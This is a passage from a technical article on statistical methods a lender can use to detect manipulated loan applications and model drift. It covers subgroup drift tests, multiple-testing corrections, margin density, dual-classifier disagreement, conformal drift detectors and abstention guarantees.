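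The researchers divided half of the data into 30 batches, chose a group at random in each run, and flipped the income labels of some of its members in the later batches. For CelebA, a set of 205,599 annotated face photographs, they blurred the group's images instead. They then compared five early batches with five late ones. With a minimum group size of 1%, DriftInspector monitored 192,099 groups in Adult and 26,597 in CelebA. The other detectors in the table monitored only overall performance.

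| Detector | Adult: missed drifts, false alarms | CelebA: missed drifts, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6%, 1.6% | 1.8%, 0% |
| DDM | 25.3%, 1.8% | 12.1%, 6.7% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26.0%, 1.8% | 1.5%, 56.6% |
| Chi-squared test | 37.7%, 7.4% | 19.8%, 17.8% |
| ADWIN | 45.4%, 0% | 24.3%, 0% |

These figures are averages over groups of many sizes. When the affected group made up 10% of the data or more, the main competing methods were nearly perfect too, so DriftInspector's advantage comes from smaller groups.

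An alarm usually covers many overlapping groups. In one run on CelebA, the blurred images were the 7.5% of the test data annotated "young", "wavy hair", "big lips" and "wearing lipstick". This group ranked 17th by t, and many of the groups above it were subsets of it, such as the images also annotated "heavy makeup". Giobergia and colleagues shorten the list by dropping a narrower group if its extra condition changes t by less than 5, which moved the blurred group to second. A fraud team would still have to work out whether to investigate a broker, the broker's young clients, or young clients in general.

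They injected all of these drifts at random, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone tries to escape detection. They also tried DriftInspector on data with real adversaries, 33,716 emails from the company Enron. They trained a spam filter on the earliest third of the emails and applied it to the rest. Spammers adapted and more spam got through, but this was visible in the overall figures, so ordinary detectors could find it too. The drift that only DriftInspector found came from the company itself, which had started sending automated internal emails containing words such as "schedule". The filter's false-positive rate for emails with those words rose from about zero to more than 80%. A drift that affects only a small group may therefore be a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of manipulation.

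In the 2024 preprint of *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia and colleagues report that longer windows somewhat improve the ranking of affected groups, with little further gain beyond five batches, but also delay the alarm.

### The price of searching

The coached broker's clients gave z = 3.65 and a p-value of about 0.00026. This is strong evidence if the lender had planned in advance to test that broker. If the lender picked the broker as the most suspicious of many groups, it has to correct for the search, for instance with the Bonferroni correction. The last column of the table shows how often a manipulation of this size, with an expected z of 3.65, would pass the corrected threshold.

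| Groups tested | p-value needed | z needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 3.02 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 4.06 | 34% |
| 192,099 | 0.00000026 | 5.15 | 7% |

The broker's result is significant when the lender tests 20 groups. It would still be significant with up to about 190 groups, but not with 1,000. With the same number of applications, the lender therefore loses power with every group it adds to the list. It can avoid some of this loss by leaving out attributes that manipulators have no reason to care about.

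Giobergia and colleagues chose their threshold of 5 by experiment because it best separated runs with drift from runs without. It is close to the 5.15 that a Bonferroni correction for the 192,099 groups in Adult would require. If t roughly follows a normal distribution, an average of 0.11 groups should exceed 5 by chance in each comparison. The measured false-alarm rate was lower, at 1.6%, probably because the groups overlap so much that false alarms tend to occur together. A lender with only 50 groups could use a much lower threshold.

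The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and reports the first k groups. With 1,000 groups, the threshold is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value but 0.0003 for the sixth. The broker would be reported if, for example, five other groups also had p-values below 0.0003.

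That could easily happen, because the broker's young clients and salaried clients each form a group too. But their alarms would all come from the same coaching, so six reported groups might be a single finding. The usual guarantee also requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Many obvious changes elsewhere make the threshold more lenient for every group, so a manipulator could cause some on purpose to keep investigators busy with extra false alarms. False-discovery control seems reasonable for choosing which groups a fraud team should look at first, but Bonferroni is safer for automatically suspending a broker.

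The lender can also split the applications in half, search one half for the most suspicious group, and test only that group in the other half. This test needs no correction for the number of groups searched, because the test half had no influence on which group was chosen. With half the data, the broker's z would be about 3.65/√2 = 2.6 and the p-value about 0.01, which is significant for a single test.

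The search half must first identify the right group. Among 1,000 unrelated groups, the largest z that arises by chance is typically about 3.4, so the broker, whose expected z is 2.6, would rank first only about one time in five. The test half would then confirm the result about 73% of the time, which makes the overall chance of detection about 15%, compared with 34% for Bonferroni on all the data. Splitting is therefore a poor choice for a fixed list of separate groups. It is more useful when nobody can count the candidate groups, or when a model can learn what the affected applications have in common.

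### SHIFT: learning a group and then testing it

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses splitting in this second way. Its framework, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large group has lost more performance than a set tolerance. It runs this test separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes.

Let $r_0(x)$ be the model's error rate in the reference period for applicants with features x, and $r_1(x)$ its error rate for such applicants in the deployment period. The change in the average error of a group A has two parts:

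$$E_1[r_1|A]-E_0[r_0|A]=\big(E_1[r_0|A]-E_0[r_0|A]\big)+E_1[r_1-r_0\,|\,A]$$

The first part, in brackets, is the effect of changed inputs. It shows how the error would have changed if the group's features had shifted while the old error rates still applied. The second part is the effect of changed outcomes for applicants with the same features. For each part, SHIFT tests the null hypothesis that the part is no larger than the tolerance τ in every group that makes up more than a share ε of both samples.

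Testing the two parts separately helps detect manipulation because they can have opposite signs. Suppose half of the applicants in a group state long job tenures and half state short ones. The model's error rate is 5% for long tenures and 15% for short ones, so the average is 10%. Brokers then persuade many applicants to exaggerate, until 80% state long tenures. At the old error rates, the average would fall to 7%. But because some applicants now falsely state long tenures, the error rate for stated long tenures rises to 14% and the average to 14.2%. The change in inputs contributes −3 percentage points and the change in outcomes +7.2. With a tolerance of five points, the total increase of 4.2 points would not be flagged, but the outcome part would exceed the tolerance.

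SHIFT uses the search half of the data to train models that estimate $r_0$ and $r_1$, for example with boosted decision trees. For the outcome test, the candidate group consists of all applicants whose estimated error rate has risen by more than τ. The search for input changes is harder because the group's own size enters the formula, so SHIFT tries a grid of possible solutions. It then checks on the test half whether the average increase in the candidate group exceeds the tolerance. A statistical correction removes most of the bias that errors in the fitted models would cause. The proof that false alarms stay at the chosen rate assumes large samples and models that improve fast enough as data accumulate.

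In a simulation with 2,000 observations, Singh and colleagues changed the outcomes only for the 7.8% of cases with extreme values of one feature. Overall accuracy fell by 0.5%. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, a kernel test of conditional independence in 26%, and MMD in 6%. When they changed the inputs instead, the detection rates were 94%, 0% and 46%, respectively. SHIFT was worse at identifying the exact members of the affected group, with an accuracy of 74% for the outcome change and 42% for the input change. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that some group has a problem, but the group SHIFT learns may include many people who aren't affected.

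If the first test rejects its null hypothesis, SHIFT is used to look for a narrower explanation. For each small set of features, it tests the null hypothesis that a change involving only those features accounts for the loss in every large enough group, within the tolerance. Failure to reject this hypothesis counts in favour of the explanation. With little data, the test rejects few of these hypotheses, so almost any feature can appear to be a possible cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected tests are likely to flag more sets of features than necessary.

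For changed inputs, a candidate explanation also assumes that the other features keep their old distribution given the changed ones. Manipulation tends to violate this assumption. If applicants state 24 months in the job instead of 18 but don't change their stated incomes, the distribution of incomes among people who state 24 months will change. The correct explanation, that only job tenure was changed, might then fail the test.

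Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. When testing for changed inputs, SHIFT found a subgroup, made up of 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of change. However, the two hospitals' data counted these visits differently, and after Singh and colleagues corrected this, the test for changed inputs was no longer significant.

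When the same feature explains both kinds of change, its definition may have changed. Manipulation has a similar effect, because an answer such as "24 months in the job" becomes less reliable once applicants know that the lender rewards it. The lender should therefore check such a feature for manipulation as well as for data errors.

In a second case, SHIFT examined a model that predicts public health insurance, after the model was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. The group it found made up about half of the new data, so this case and the hospital study provide little evidence of how well SHIFT finds small hidden groups. A test on online comments is more relevant to small groups. A classifier of toxic comments was only 1.3% less accurate for comments that mentioned women, but SHIFT found evidence that accuracy had fallen by more than five points in some group with at least 5% of the comments.

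### Searching without outcomes

DriftInspector and SHIFT both need labels that show whether the model's predictions were right. Giobergia and colleagues list loan approval among the applications where labels gradually become available, but a broker can do a lot of damage in the months before the first defaults. The labels may also be false. If the lender counts a loan as good after six on-time payments, a broker can make those payments for the client. Accuracy would appear unchanged, and neither method would detect anything. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

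Giobergia and colleagues leave the label-free search for drifting groups to future work. But their formula for t works for any yes-or-no property, so the lender could count the applicants in each group who say they have been in their job for two to three years. This gives t = 3.7 for the coached broker, which is below the threshold of 5.

Subset scanning is a more general method for unlabelled data. It gives every group a score for how much it has changed, takes the highest score, and asks how high that maximum would be by chance. For the share of applicants with some property, a suitable score is the log-likelihood ratio

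$$\Lambda(A)=n_0\,D(\hat p_0\|\bar p)+n_1\,D(\hat p_1\|\bar p)$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group's numbers of applications in the two samples, $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ the shares with the property, $\bar p$ the share in both samples together, and D the KL divergence between two shares. The search statistic is the maximum, $\Lambda^*=\max_A\Lambda(A)$. For the coached broker, Λ is 6.7. Twice this value is 13.4, which is almost exactly the square of the z of 3.65.

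A permutation test gives the p-value. After each shuffle of the sample labels, the lender recomputes every group's score and records only the maximum. This accounts for the search over many groups, so the test needs no Bonferroni correction. When the groups overlap heavily, the test is less strict than Bonferroni, because 50 groups with nearly the same members are about as likely to produce a false alarm as one group.

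Scanning can also combine groups, for example to find several small brokers who use the same trick. With 200 brokers there are $2^{200}$ possible sets, but if all brokers had the same share in the reference sample, the lender only has to sort them by their current share and score the top one, the top two, and so on. The best set must be one of these, because replacing a member with a broker of the same size and a higher share always raises the score. Sorting by share also works when brokers differ in size. Because the search covers so many sets, the highest-scoring one will have a z of about 9 by chance even if 200 equally large brokers all behave as before. The lender must therefore compare its score with those from shuffled data, not with the usual tables.

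All of these searches rely on attributes the lender has recorded. In medical imaging, the features that distinguish an affected group are often unknown or missing from the records. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm trained on people of all ages but then used mostly for elderly patients. Out-of-distribution detection, which looks for unusual individual inputs, misses such a change in the mix of patients.

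*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compares whole samples of images with three tests. The first is a classifier test that compares a neural network's average output on held-out images from the two samples, rather than measuring its accuracy. The second is an MMD test whose kernel includes a trained network. The third applies Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the monitored model's predictions, the pipeline that worked best for Rabanser and colleagues. None needs outcome labels for the new images. The researchers consider the classifier test particularly promising for monitoring medical devices after approval.

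These tests show that the mix of patients has changed but do not identify the affected group. A lender could look for such a group by splitting its data again. It would train the classifier on one half and write a short rule describing the applications that the classifier scores as most typical of the new period. It would then test on the other half whether applications that fit the rule have become more common. This would find a broker who floods the lender with similar applications, even if no one had recorded the broker's name.

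### Groups below the minimum size

DriftInspector and SHIFT both ignore groups below a minimum size. This limits the number of comparisons and prevents alarms about a handful of people, but it can also let manipulation in small groups go undetected. With a minimum of 1%, a broker who brings in 0.9% of the applications is not checked as a separate group, even if all of the clients lie. A larger broker can avoid the check by splitting the business among five accounts with 0.9% each. The lender could counter this by adding an attribute that the accounts share, such as the bank account that receives the commissions.

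Both methods can also miss new groups. DriftInspector fixes its list of groups at training time, so the list omits any broker who starts working with the lender later, even one who comes to supply 10% of the applications. SHIFT learns its candidate group from current data, but the group must also exceed the minimum in the reference sample. The lender should therefore report new or fast-growing brokers separately and update the list of groups more often than it retrains the model.

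Lowering the minimum group size helps only up to a point. Many more combinations then qualify, which raises the threshold for all of them, and each new group has few members. Singh and colleagues recommend groups of at least 100 data points for reasonable power. That is 10% of a deployment sample of 1,000 applications, and detectors of overall accuracy already did well with groups of that size in the experiments with DriftInspector. To benefit from searching for smaller groups, the lender would have to combine several months of applications, which gives a broker more time before the alarm.

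## Testing within the classifier's decision regions

A search over subgroups doesn't distinguish changes that affect loan decisions from changes that don't. Brokers gain only when the lender's decision changes, so the lender can narrow its search by checking where applications fall relative to its model's decisions.

Manipulation takes effort and risks discovery, so the temptation is greatest for applicants who fall a little short of approval. Applicants whom the model would approve anyway have no reason to lie, and those far below the requirements would have to lie a great deal. Manipulation should therefore move applications from just below the approval boundary to just above it. It should also change the approved group, because some new members resemble earlier approved applicants only in the falsified features. The lender can count the applications near the boundary, or it can compare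 this month's approved applications with earlier approved ones.

### Margin density

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) presents Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), which monitors the margin density, the share of inputs that fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. MD3 needs no labels until it raises an alarm.

The definition is simplest for a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, where w contains a weight for each feature and b is a constant, and approves the application if the score is positive. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the weights to leave as wide a gap as possible between the two classes, while allowing some exceptions. Its margin is the band where the score lies between −1 and 1. The margin density of n applications is

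$$\mathrm{MD}=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:\ |w\cdot x_i+b|\le 1\}$$

Suppose the lender's score is 0.04 × (months in the job − 24) + 0.05 × (income in thousands − 40). A client with 10 months in the job and an income of 30,000 scores −1.06, a clear refusal. If the client claims 40 months instead, the score rises to 0.14. The lender now approves the application, but it lies inside the margin.

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the margin can consist of the inputs whose two class probabilities differ by at most 0.5, which means a repayment probability between 25% and 75%. Some classifiers, such as simple decision trees, give only a decision. For these, Sethi and Kantardzic train an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote, and give each member a random selection of the features. In their experiments, 20 decision trees each used half of the features. If each tree votes only to approve or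 reject, an application is in the margin when between 5 and 15 trees vote to approve it.

Uncertainty in the ensemble's vote can be a sign of manipulation. If a client falsifies only job tenure, the trees that rely on tenure will vote to approve, while the trees without it will still vote to refuse. This split puts the application in the margin. As in the tests of each feature given the others, the unaltered features provide the evidence against the false one.

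This works only if the classifier spreads its weight over many features. Sethi and Kantardzic also tried a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. On a dataset of phishing websites, the detector raised no alarms with this model, and accuracy was the same as without a detector.

### The alarm rule

MD3 updates a running average after each input:

$$\mathrm{MD}_t=\lambda\,\mathrm{MD}_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,S(x_t),\qquad \lambda=\frac{N-1}{N}$$

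S(x) is 1 if the input is in the margin and 0 otherwise, and N determines how quickly old inputs lose their influence. To find out what is normal, the operator splits the training data into several parts, trains the classifier on all but one, measures the margin density on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The results have a mean $\mathrm{MD}_{ref}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{ref}$. MD3 raises an alarm if

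$$|\mathrm{MD}_t-\mathrm{MD}_{ref}|>\theta\,\sigma_{ref}$$

where the operator chooses θ, usually between 0 and 3. A fall in margin density counts as well as a rise, because many inputs may lie in the margin from the start and drift can move them out.

After an alarm, the operator obtains labels for the next N inputs and retrains the classifier if its accuracy has clearly fallen. The lender cannot wait for repayments, but it could ask those applicants for payslips to check what they stated.

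Suppose 20% of the lender's applications normally lie in the margin, and brokers turn 4% of all applications from clear refusals into narrow approvals. The share in the margin rises to 24%. With 5,000 reference and 1,000 deployment applications, a z-test on this share gives z = 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.004. The lender needs no correction for multiple tests because it runs only one, based on whether each application lies in the margin.

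MD3 would often react faster. With N = 500 and five parts of 1,000 applications each, $\sigma_{ref}$ is about 1.3 percentage points. At θ = 2, the running average typically crosses the threshold after about 500 applications from the new period. However, the average fluctuates even when nothing has changed, and the lender checks it after every application, so θ = 2 would cause roughly one false alarm per 2,000 to 2,500 applications. Raising θ to 3 would reduce that to about one per 20,000, but would delay the alarm about the brokers to around 1,500 applications.

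Sethi and Kantardzic used θ = 2 and had few false alarms, probably because the parts of their training data were small. In one email dataset, each part contained fewer than 200 emails. With parts that small, $\sigma_{ref}$ is about twice the usual fluctuation of the running average, so an alarm required a larger change than θ = 2 suggests.

### How well MD3 works on ordinary drift

Sethi and Kantardzic compared MD3 with HDDDM, the Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Methodology, a detector that does not use the classifier. HDDDM makes a histogram of each feature, measures its distance from the reference histogram, and averages these distances. In a simulation with two features, they moved one class the same distance either away from the SVM's boundary or towards it, and the Hellinger distance was the same in both cases. Moving the class away left the SVM's error rate unchanged and lowered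 its margin density by 4 percentage points, while moving it towards the boundary raised the error rate by 5 points and the margin density by 42.

They then added artificial drift to six standard datasets by swapping the values of some features within one class. When they swapped the quarter of the features that mattered most for classification, all the detectors flagged the drift. When they swapped the least important quarter, which hardly affected accuracy, MD3 raised no alarms and HDDDM raised 12 in total.

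They also used four security datasets that already contained drift: two of emails, one of websites, and one of network connections. Each detector triggered retraining when labels confirmed its alarm. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent. "All labels" is a detector that receives the correct label for every input.

| Data | No detector | All labels | MD3 with SVM | MD3 with ensemble | HDDDM |
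|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 80.7 |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Phishing | 86.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| Network intrusion | 79.6 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 87.2 |

Both versions of MD3 had two false alarms across the four datasets, and HDDDM had seven. Every alarm requires labels, so MD3 needed labels for about 11% of the inputs on average, compared with 19% for HDDDM. False alarms also matter for security. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that an adversary can deliberately trigger an oversensitive detector to waste the operator's money.

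MD3 has a clear advantage over HDDDM, although HDDDM led to slightly better accuracy on the phishing websites because it prompted one more useful update. The tests do not show that MD3 works against attackers who adapt to it. The datasets come from fields with real attackers, but the data already existed, so those attackers could not have reacted to the detector.

MD3 may also ignore too much. In a simulation with 20 features, 15 of them relevant, Sethi and Kantardzic shifted a growing number of features. The classifier's average uncertainty began to rise after one relevant feature had changed, the margin density after six, and the error rate after seven. They consider MD3's late reaction an advantage, because the ensemble could still classify correctly until then. But a lender that wants to know about manipulation would find an alarm useful while the model still works, and the average uncertainty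 would have provided one much earlier.

### Manipulation that skips the margin

Margin density does not change if applications move from one side of the margin to the other without landing inside it. If the brokers rewrote the same 4% of applications so thoroughly that their scores rose from −1.06 to 2, the margin density would stay at 20%, and the lender would not detect the change however many applications it collected. A test on the approval rate would still detect an increase, as it did when predictions served as the context.

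Sethi and Kantardzic had already found a case of this kind in their first simulations. When all the features shifted at once and the inputs stayed far from the boundary, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the SVM's margin density fell by only 5 points and the ensemble's did not change. They considered such a shift rare in practice and suggested a separate detector for new kinds of input. That judgment is reasonable for natural drift, which seldom affects every important feature in the same month, but someone who fills in the whole form can easily change them all.

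The ensemble detects manipulation when its trees disagree, so it fails when a broker falsifies tenure, income and debts together. Every tree then has enough false information to vote for approval, so the trees agree and the application looks safe.

### A second classifier that users cannot probe

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in their work on adversarial drift, attribute this failure to how much the deployed model reveals. An adversary who probes it gradually learns which features matter. Security researchers usually advise using as many informative features as possible to make evasion harder. But an adversary who learns all of those features then knows how to imitate a legitimate input in each of them.

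Their alternative, Predict-Detect, divides the features between two classifiers, a prediction model and a detection model. Both are trained to tell legitimate from malicious inputs, but users receive only the prediction model's decisions. Because the detection model's features have no effect on those decisions, an attacker cannot learn how useful they are by submitting test applications.

The lender would still ask for every feature on the form and would hide only the importance of some of them. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that this respects Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if its design is public. To give both models enough information, they rank the features by how well each separates the classes and assign them alternately to the two models. Each model receives the complete input but was trained with the other model's features replaced by constant values.

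On ordinary applications the two models usually agree, because both are trained to predict the same outcome. A manipulated application is adapted only to the prediction model, so if its hidden features still resemble those of a risky applicant, the detection model will reject it while the prediction model approves it. Predict-Detect therefore monitors how often the models disagree, using the same running average and alarm rule as MD3.

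Suppose each of the lender's models is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of ordinary applications. If 4% of applications are manipulated and the models disagree on 90% of these, the overall disagreement rate rises to 12.7%. With 5,000 reference and 1,000 deployment applications, this increase gives a z of 3.1, whereas the margin density would not change.

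The lender can improve on this by counting only applications that the prediction model approves and the detection model refuses. Applicants don't falsify applications to get refused, so cases where only the detection model approves are noise. If half of ordinary applicants are good risks, the share of applications counted would rise from 4.75% to 8.2%, and z would be 4.4.

These figures depend heavily on the accuracy of the models, and repayment is much harder to predict than whether an email is spam. If both models were right only 75% of the time, they would disagree on 37.5% of ordinary applications. The same manipulation would raise the rate to about 39%, giving a z of only 0.9. A lender with weak models would need far more data, or hidden features that are hard to falsify.

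### Detection and labelling cost

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated manipulation on four datasets. One was synthetic, and the others contained mouse movements of humans and bots, phishing websites, and handwritten 0s and 8s. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, with the main attack in the second half. The simulated adversary avoided inputs on which the deployed model seemed uncertain. They compared Predict-Detect with MD3, with a model they never updated, and with a detector that received every label. After a confirmed alarm, Predict-Detect either kept the division of the features or divided them again. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

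| Data | No detector | All labels | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same division | Predict-Detect, new division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2 | 95.7 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 93.7 |
| Mouse movements | 74.3 | 97.7 | 73.9 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| Phishing | 68.9 | 93.8 | 68.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Digits | 71.9 | 95.6 | 71.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 |

MD3 detected none of these attacks and Predict-Detect detected all of them. In longer streams with five attacks, MD3 detected two of the five on both the website and digit datasets and none on the others. Predict-Detect recovered from the attacks in every stream. It raised exactly five alarms per dataset when it divided the features again after each attack, but between five and seven when it kept the old division, so some of those were false.

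In the longer streams, Predict-Detect needed labels for 5% to 7% of the inputs, with an average of 5.5% across both versions. Each alarm led to a request for 1,000 labels, which is 1% of a stream of 100,000 inputs, so confirming five attacks requires labels for at least 5% of the inputs. The percentage would be lower in a stream with rarer attacks. The lender should therefore plan its labeling around the number of alarms it expects, regardless of how many applications it receives.

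A lender can also use disagreement between its models to choose which applications to check. In a synthetic stream where only 5% of the inputs were malicious, Sethi and Kantardzic labelled 25 of the 500 inputs that followed an alarm. When they chose the 25 at random, about 4% were malicious. When they took up to half of them from the inputs on which the models disagreed, 48% were malicious. As a result, the retrained model's F-measure, which combines precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1, was 0.84 instead of 0.66. A lender with a few investigators could send them the disputed applications first and keep some of the checks for randomly chosen ones.

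Using a hidden model reduces accuracy because the prediction model cannot use all the features. When the features in five security datasets were split equally between the two models, the weaker model was 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model with all the features. Hiding a quarter of the important features worked about as well as hiding half, but hiding only a tenth caused extra false alarms on two datasets.

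The simulations favour Predict-Detect in several ways. The legitimate inputs never changed, so the results do not show how often an ordinary change would make the models disagree. If many more self-employed people start to apply, and one model handles them worse than the other, disagreement will rise without any manipulation.

The simulated adversary could also learn only from the prediction model's answers, but a broker may know from experience with other lenders that good applicants have long tenures, low debts and steady incomes. The broker can falsify all of these without knowing which ones this lender uses. If the manipulated applications imitate legitimate ones perfectly in every feature, the two models will agree as often as usual. Dividing the features again after an attack gave better accuracy on most of the data, but it puts formerly hidden features into the prediction model, where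 an adversary could learn about them over several rounds. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend keeping the old division as long as the retrained models are accurate enough.

### Comparing inputs with others in the same class

Margin density and disagreement reduce each input to a yes-or-no answer. A finer comparison measures how closely a newly approved application resembles earlier approved ones. It can rank individual applications for review, whereas the conditional MMD test with predictions as context gives one result for the whole sample.

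Yang, Lie and Papernot, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, describe two detectors that do this for malware. Transcend uses conformal p-values, which show how unusual an input is compared with past members of a class. The p-value of an input for a class is the share of that class's training examples that are at least as dissimilar to the rest of the class as the input is. Transcend combines two quantities:

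- The credibility is the p-value for the predicted class.
- The confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

Their product is high if the input fits the predicted class and no other. An input counts as drifting if the product is low. The operator chooses the measure of dissimilarity.

CADE, the other detector, compresses each input with an autoencoder that is also trained to place inputs of the same class close together and inputs of different classes far apart. The drift score of a new input is its distance to the nearest class centre, so a high score means the input is far from every known class.

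A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the autoencoder gives each loan application two coordinates, with the approved class centred at (0, 0) and the refused class at (4, 0). The boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. For Transcend, the lender measures dissimilarity by distance from this boundary, as Yang and colleagues did, so an approved application counts as more typical the further it is from the boundary on the approved side. Each class has 100 earlier applications.

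| New application, all approved | Position | CADE: distance to nearest centre | Distance from boundary | Transcend: credibility × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| Narrow approval | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Odd combination of features | (0, 3) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Extreme values | (−3, 0) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The narrow approval has a credibility of 0.03 because only three of the 100 earlier approved applications were as close to the boundary. Two earlier refused applications were at least as far into the approved side, so its confidence is 0.98 and the product of the two scores is 0.03. Transcend would send this application to an investigator first. CADE would start with the other two unusual applications, which are furthest from both centres. With this measure of dissimilarity, Transcend gives the extreme application a perfect score.

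In 2026, Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto found that this difference matters when someone changes malware to get past a classifier. They counted an attempt as successful only if the classifier called the malware harmless and the drift detector did not flag it for human inspection. Larger changes generally fooled the classifier more often. With CADE, however, very large changes could lower the success rate because they moved samples far from the centre of the harmless class. Transcendent, a newer version of Transcend, did not give the same protection, since a sample far from the centre can also be far from the boundary and so appear typical.

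An adversary may therefore have to choose between fooling the classifier and staying close to ordinary inputs, but only if the detector measures the relevant distance. A lender could use both kinds of distance, with a correction for running two tests, to cover applications that are narrowly approved as well as those that look implausibly strong.

Both detectors examine one input at a time, so they can miss a change made up of individually ordinary applications. To test the whole sample, the lender can compute the credibility of each new approved application by comparing it with earlier approved ones that the lender did not use for training. If approved applications have not changed, each new one is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones, so about 5% should have a credibility of 0.05 or less, about 10% should have 0.1 or less, and so on. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can check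 this separately for each decision. It would also detect an excess of very high values, such as a batch of applications that all resemble the extreme one in the table.

### What theory guarantees if the model can abstain

The detectors described so far do not guarantee that the model is right about the inputs they leave unflagged. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* that such a guarantee is possible for arbitrary new inputs if the model may abstain on some of them. The model needs this option because an adversary who finds a single mistake could otherwise submit the same input repeatedly.

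Their method abstains where plausible classifiers disagree. Suppose the lender considers only rules that approve applicants whose job tenure exceeds some cutoff. Suppose also that in its training data, everyone with a tenure below 20 months defaulted, everyone above 28 months repaid, and no one fell in between. Cutoffs of 20 and 28 months then fit the data equally well. The choice between them matters little if hardly any new applications fall in that gap, but if 15% do, the lender should set those aside for checking.

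The algorithm, Rejectron, does this for more complicated classes of rules:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. It looks for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
3. It abstains on every input where h and c disagree, then looks for another such rule among the remaining inputs.
4. It stops when no such rule exists, which takes fewer than 1/ε rounds.

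One of the theorems covers an adversary who knows everything about the training data and the classifier. There are n labelled training inputs and n honest new inputs, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The adversary may replace any number of the new inputs with anything at all. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε* of the resulting inputs, and Rejectron would abstain on at most a share ε* of the original honest ones, where

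$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. For linear classifiers it is the number of features plus one.

The proof uses the fact that the correct rule is one of the candidates and agrees with h on all the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε* of the remaining new inputs, Rejectron could choose the correct rule as c and would not stop yet. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, and honest new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it will rarely abstain on them.

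The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Some rule in the chosen class must give the right answer for every input, and that rule must stay the same after deployment. The learner must also receive the new inputs as a batch before it decides where to abstain, and it must be able to find the rule with the fewest errors on any given dataset.

The bound is loose for realistic amounts of data. With five features, 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 18%. Reducing it to 5% would take more than 83,000 inputs of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes of rules, no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ dependence by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The bound also doesn't limit how many manipulated inputs Rejectron rejects, and it shouldn't. If an adversary replaced 30% of the inputs, Rejectron might abstain on all of them and on up to ε* of the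 honest ones.

For gaming, the crucial assumption is that the correct rule stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, where legality depends only on the image, so an unusual version of such an image is still illegal. With loan applications, however, false statements change how well a given form predicts repayment. The correct answer for that form can then change, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem therefore protects the lender against unfamiliar applications, but not against false ones that look familiar.

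A version of the result allows for exceptions. If some rule is wrong on at most a share η of both the training and the new data, the method's error and abstention rates are roughly on the order of √η, and no method can guarantee much lower rates. Even if the best rule is wrong only 1% of the time, these rates would be around 10%, ignoring constant factors. Exceptions are much more common in loans, since some people with excellent applications lose their jobs and default.

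Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a variant that uses no labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many of the new ones, and abstains where they disagree. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the new data. The simplest version achieved high accuracy and abstained mostly on the capitals. They warn against using the approach where abstentions would mainly affect people poorly represented in the training data. For example, a lender that sends every unfamiliar application to a slow manual check could disadvantage them.

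Later work tests the whole batch of new inputs instead of abstaining on some of them. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan study a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled new data. The learner runs a test and, if the data pass, outputs a classifier with low error on the new distribution. To be useful, the test must also usually pass when the distribution has not changed.

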